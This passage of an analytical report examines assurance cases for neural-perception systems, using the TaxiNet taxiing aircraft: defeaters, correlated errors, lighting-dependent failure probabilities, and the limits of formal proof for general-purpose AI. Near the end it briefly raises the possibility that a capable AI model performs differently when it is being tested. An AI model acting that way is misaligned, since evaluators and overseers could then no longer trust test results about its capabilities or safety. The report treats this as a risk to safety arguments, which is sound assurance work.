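The author constructed the argument below, and neither Boeing nor Păsăreanu and colleagues have endorsed it. Its top claim is that the aircraft has at most a 35% probability of breaking a limit within 40 steps. No airport would accept that risk, but a published result supports the claim. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) calculated a probability of 30.7% for the same system. This was the worst case across starting conditions that gave the aircraft at least a 90% chance of beginning in the central band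 and pointing straight.

Only the template's third goal needs to change. It becomes "the calculated probability is at most 35%" instead of "no violation", because PRISM gives a probability here rather than a yes-or-no result.

| Goal and premise | Defeater | Evidence that could remove it | Sign in operation that would revive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: the aircraft responds to each command as the model predicts | Its turns may be wider on a wet surface | Trials on wet and dry taxiways | Its track differs from the predicted one |
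| Model: the network's error rates stay as measured | A mechanic may refit the camera at a different angle | New labelled images after every repair or update | Readings disagree with satellite positions more often than the tables predict |
| Model: an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely | A long shadow may mislead the network for several images | Recordings of whole taxis, with runs of errors counted | The same wrong reading several times in a row |
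| Model: the light and weather are like those in the test images | The aircraft may taxi mostly at night | Error rates for each condition, and a log of when the aircraft taxis | A light meter or weather report outside the tested range |
| Model: the aircraft starts close to the line and pointing straight | The pilot may switch the system on during a turn | Records of where pilots switch it on | A start outside the central band |
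| Specification: 8 metres and 35 degrees are safe limits | A wing tip may hit something while the aircraft is inside them | A survey of the taxiways | A near miss inside the limits |
| Result: the calculation used the right error rates | Somebody may have copied them wrongly | An independent recount | An update to the network without a new calculation |
| Checker: PRISM calculates the probability correctly | It may have a bug | The same result from a different checker | A new version gives a different answer |

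The doubts in the last two rows are realistic. In the published tables for the guarded system, the position counts add up to 9,184, although only 9,125 images passed the check. The effect on the rates is probably small, but neither a model checker nor a test of the template's logic would detect the mismatch. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that a second tool, which calculates the confidence intervals, sometimes failed to give wider intervals for higher confidence levels. They suspect that its optimiser couldn't handle probabilities around one in a million.

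The last column of the table lists specific checks based on Ammann's proposal for monitoring. Some need equipment that the aircraft may not have. For example, engineers can't detect a camera's misreadings from the camera alone, so they need another source of information about the aircraft's position. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include such checks in their safety-case templates for autonomous systems, with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The light meter would be an environmental guard.

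### Errors that come in runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are representative and that the distribution of images doesn't change. The premise about successive errors is less visible, because it follows from using a Markov chain. Their tables can't be used to test it, because they count each image separately and would look the same whether the errors were scattered or came in runs.

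The author's hand calculation shows how much this could matter. To drift off the right side of the taxiway in three steps, the aircraft must first turn right by mistake and then twice fail to correct its course. In the model, these mistakes have probabilities of 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172. If they are independent, the probability of all three is

$$0.266 \times 0.199 \times 0.172 \approx 0.009$$

If one shadow tends to cause all three mistakes, the probability that they occur together can be as high as 0.172, the smallest of their individual probabilities, even if those individual probabilities stay the same. That is about 19 times the figure under independence. This is an extreme case, and errors could also be related in a way that makes this failure rarer. But images taken moments apart show nearly the same scene, so it isn't safe to assume independence by default.

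The guard has a similar weakness. In the model, each new image has a 17.9% chance of failing the check regardless of what came before, so the chance of ten failures in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But if dirt on the lens makes one image fail, the next will probably fail too. The system would then abort more often than the model predicts, which is inconvenient but not dangerous if aborting is safe.

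### When the light fades

Watson and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2023 analysis, divided the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's estimate of heading was right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each condition and calculated the worst probability of breaking a limit over two spells of 20 steps:

| Lighting | Worst probability of breaking a limit |
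|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The figure in the last row comes from treating the light as drawn at random at every step, so the single table describes an aircraft for which day and night can switch from one step to the next. Judging by the accuracy figures, about 43% of the images were bright.

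Suppose a reviewer of the constructed argument asks how often the aircraft will taxi in the dark, and nobody knows. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the premise about light and weather becomes unsupported, which makes the goal about the model unsupported, and then the top claim. The other three goals keep their values. A tool such as Isabelle/SACM would report nothing, because no file has changed.

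Here the developers can say more than that the top claim is "unsupported", because Watson and colleagues measured what happens in the dark. If the aircraft taxis only at night, the probability can be as high as 55.1%, so the top claim is false according to the more detailed model. If it taxis only in bright light, the probability is at most 3.0%, and the developers could claim a bound much lower than 35%.

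They might therefore restrict the system to bright light and claim a probability of at most 5%. They would need to define "bright" and have somebody enforce the restriction. Checking the light before the aircraft starts moving isn't enough, because the probability rises to 32.3% if darkness falls halfway through the taxi. The light meter would have to keep working throughout, and the pilot would have to take over when it gave a warning.

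Alternatively, the developers could stop assuming anything about the order of bright and dark spells. Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers every order. From suitable starting positions, the probability of breaking a limit within $k$ spells of 20 steps is at most

$$1 - (1 - 0.306)^k$$

This gives about 31% for one spell, 52% for two and 67% for three. The developers have one fewer premise to defend, but a 67% bound is useless as a safety guarantee. Watson and colleagues advise taking such high figures "with a grain of salt", because the model simplifies the real system. That is fair, but the same caution applies to the reassuring 3.0%.

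### Two readings from one image

The table of premises omits the 2023 model's assumption that the position and heading readings are unrelated. PRISM draws each reading from a separate table, but TaxiNet gets both from the same image, so whatever causes an error in one may also affect the other. The premise about successive images doesn't cover this. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention the simplification in a footnote and say that a joint table would be more precise, but an author who built an argument from the main text could easily miss it.

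Watson and colleagues did use joint tables, and they print some of the counts, so readers can check the premise. The comparison here is this report's own and combines their bright and dark images. For an aircraft on the line and pointing straight, when the network got the position right, it read the heading as "left" 665 times and "straight" 1,463 times. The ratio is 0.45, as the 2023 model predicts.

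The premise fails badly for an aircraft that is left of the line but pointing straight. When the network wrongly placed this aircraft on the line, it read the heading as "left" 804 times and "straight" 248 times. That ratio of 3.2 is about seven times what the model predicts.

By luck, this error is often harmless. An aircraft to the left of the line should turn right, and the controller also turns right if it estimates that the aircraft is on the line but pointing left, so its mistakes about position and heading cancel out. In the 2023 model, the controller makes the correct turn from this position about 55% of the time, but the printed counts suggest about 85%. The hidden premise therefore makes the aircraft look less safe here than it is. At other positions, it could make the aircraft look safer than it is.

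Joint tables remove this premise, but Watson and colleagues still assume that the error rates depend only on the lighting and on the bands the aircraft is in. The central band extends 1.6 metres either side of the line, and the network may well make more errors when the aircraft is at one edge of the band than when it is in the middle. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in their conclusion, so a reader who finds it there can add a row to the table.

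### Harm, and a world without bands

The taxiing aircraft's specification consists of two limits on measurable quantities. If wing tips are a concern, engineers can survey the taxiway and change the limits. A general-purpose AI system needs a much broader specification, such as Dalrymple and colleagues' example that it never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person. To prove this, somebody must first define "harm" and "cause" mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues say that neither is easy to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist, and they suggest using several specifications at once.

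People may also disagree about the definition, such as whether losing a job to the system counts as harm. The defeater "this specification permits something harmful" would then stay open however much evidence the developers collected. Somebody has to decide, and the assurance case can record who decided and who objected. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation. Ammann plans research on how people affected by a system could deliberate and bargain over such choices. Such deliberation might make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't end the disagreement.

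The world model is at least as difficult. Păsăreanu and colleagues could measure error rates because there were only 15 combinations of position and heading, and every test image came with the right answer. For an AI agent that writes software, sends emails and negotiates with suppliers, nobody has a list of the states its surroundings can be in, and often nobody knows the right answer for a given situation even afterwards.

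Stable error rates are also a much less plausible premise for such a system. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. Unlike TaxiNet, a capable general-purpose model might perform differently because it is being tested, a possibility that anyone making an inability argument has to consider.

A cautious world model might avoid these problems by allowing for everything an AI agent could encounter, but it would then probably show only that harm can't be ruled out. The rule for unpredictable lighting allowed for only two conditions, in any order, and even so the bound was useless after three short spells.

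Proof is more promising where people already agree on the specification and understand the surroundings well. An AI system that helps balance an electricity grid would be an example, because engineers have established limits for frequency and voltage and good models of how grids behave. Software is another example, so ARIA's turn to cybersecurity is reasonable. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attack. Its seven assumptions concern only a computer, which is far easier to describe than a society.

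Developers of any system also have to decide what to do when evidence during operation revives a doubt. The taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait for the pilot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, points out that stopping can itself be dangerous, for example when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. An AI agent that has already sent an email or released faulty software can't undo the damage by stopping, so its operators would need a warning before it acts.
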